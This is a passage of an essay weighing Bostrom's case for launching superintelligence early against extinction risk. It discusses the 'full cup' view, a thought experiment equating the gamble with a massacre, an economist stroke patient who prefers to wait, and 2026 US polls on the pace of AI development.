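Bostrom also considers the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is bad but further years add little. This would support a much longer wait, because most of the extra years gained from success would be worth little, and the young would have the most to lose. He thinks the view is tempting mainly because old age now brings illness, loneliness and pain. In his view, an 80-year-old with a young body, and with friends who could also expect to live for centuries, would have as much reason to go on as anyone. He also cites Tsevat's elderly hospital patients, few of whom would give up much of their remaining time for better health.

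Bostrom is probably right that the cup doesn't fill at 70, but the young can object without relying on the full cup view. He judges who is worse off by how people would fare without superintelligence, and a catastrophe would change who that is. The 85-year-old would have had 85 years of life and the ten-year-old only ten. If priority goes to whoever ends up with the shortest life, the child's death counts for more, even if the old woman could have enjoyed another thousand years.

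Even if the poor and sick should be helped first, that doesn't justify every way of helping them. A patient may deserve to be first in the queue for a kidney, but that doesn't entitle her to one of her neighbour's. Many poor and sick people also have needs that others could meet without endangering anyone, by providing money, clean water or better pain relief.

Many old people wouldn't press their claim anyway. Bostrom points out that a grandmother may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but that they may want an earlier one for hers, so he expects the two concerns to roughly cancel out.

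### Killing 97% to benefit 3%

Bostrom writes in a footnote to his paper that his probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. A LessWrong reader applied this to a case in which someone could give 3% of people 1,400 more years of life by killing the other 97% today. The average would be 42 years, the same as for a 97% risk of killing everyone. Under Bostrom's simplest model, both are therefore better than carrying on with an average of 40 years left.

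The reader thought nearly everyone would find the massacre horrifying, and argued that Bostrom's gamble is worse because the surviving 3% of today's population, 240 million people, could have children and rebuild, whereas a failed gamble would leave nobody to do so. To remove other differences, the reader suggested choosing the survivors at random, or in large groups so that families stayed together. The reader added that a lower figure would not help much. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the timing model is when it reaches about 32%, which by the same reasoning is equivalent to killing two and a half billion people for the benefit of the rest.

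Bostrom replied that the simple model leaves a lot out, and he gave two other answers. First, killing a random group of people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the results are equally good. Second, the massacre would leave people with very unequal lives, which matters to those who care about equality of outcomes as well as equality of chances.

The first answer suits a bystander better than a developer, because someone who launches a system knowing that it will probably kill everyone is doing more than allowing progress. The second answer is sound up to a point, but it is odd to count equality in favor of an outcome in which everyone is dead.

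Frick's work suggests a better answer. He noticed that his theory might permit a lottery in which doctors kill the losers in medical experiments, as long as the results meant that everyone had better chances before the draw than they would without the lottery. He replied that people must be able to justify each stage of a plan to everyone it affects. After the draw, the doctors would have to kill people they know to be losers, and those people could reasonably object. Unlike the massacre, the gamble has no such stage, because nobody ever has to pick out the victims.

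So there is a real difference between the gamble and the massacre, but the reader is right about the arithmetic. Anyone who recoils from the massacre must accept that raising average life expectancy isn't enough to make a policy acceptable, and the 97% threshold is based only on average life expectancy.

### A patient who would rather wait

Miller, an economist, writes in *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me* that he had a stroke at 57 and now lives with constant pain and an impaired right side. A cluster of fragile blood vessels deep in his brain caused the stroke, and surgery there would be extremely risky. He might benefit enormously from better medicine, and he already relies on AI for advice about treatments. But he opposes AI progress because he thinks an AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction or something worse if nobody first learned how to give it human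 values.

His own choice about treatment resembles Bostrom's example of the heart patient. He could have radiation, which might lower his risk of another stroke over several years or might do nothing, or he could wait and accept a risk of a few per cent a year. His doctors disagreed, and his beliefs about AI inclined him to wait. He thought that if AI kills everyone, he would have gone through an unpleasant treatment for nothing, and that if it transforms medicine, a robot surgeon may soon be able to operate safely.

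By Bostrom's account, illness gives Miller a reason to want superintelligence sooner, but it needn't make him want it now. Suppose he has 25 years left and puts the risk at 70%, falling by 10% a year. Under the timing model, he should then wait about nine years, even if he cares only about himself. Häggström, who is 58, also fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, and calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent". Two men in their late fifties can't speak for the old and the sick, but their views show that nobody should claim to speak for such people without asking them how large they think the risk is.

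Miller also fears a fate worse than death, such as a stroke that would leave him conscious, in agony and unable to move or communicate. He thinks a badly designed AI could do something similar to everyone. When the risk is only to his own brain, he can weigh it himself and choose to wait.

### What people say they would accept

Most Americans want AI developers to be more careful. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre, in late September 2026. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% said too slowly, and a quarter said the pace was about right, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was too fast.

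Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Offered four options on the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Most respondents (86%) supported independent safety standards, even if they delayed development. Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, who are best placed to take the risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans would rather slow development than stop it.

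Another September poll, by the research company Public First, came closer to asking about a trade-off. It found that 48% of Americans would pause work on more advanced AI systems, while 31% would continue for the benefits. The figures were reported by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026). In the same poll, 78% saw at least some risk that AI would destroy humanity, including 17% who thought it almost certain.

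It is hard to know how seriously people mean such answers. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Perhaps those who thought extinction likely but didn't prioritize AI expected it to be far off, felt they could do nothing about it, or hadn't thought much about the question before the poll.

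None of these questions included both the potential benefit and the odds. Kruger's *Should we build ASI* contains one that does. In its scenario, experts know how to build superintelligence but will do so only if a majority votes yes in a global vote. If they build it, there is a 90% chance of utopia, in which people have cures for every disease, can live as long as they want, and are all richer than the richest person alive today, and a 10% chance that every human dies.

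A person who cared only about their own expected years should vote yes, since a 10% risk is far below even the 33% threshold for gaining 20 years. But they might prefer to wait until the risk was 2%, which the question doesn't allow. They might also think that a majority has no right to decide this for everyone else. If 51% of the world voted yes, they would be risking the lives of nearly four billion people who had not. The polls of Americans represent only about 4% of the world's population, and about two billion children would be too young to take part in a global vote.
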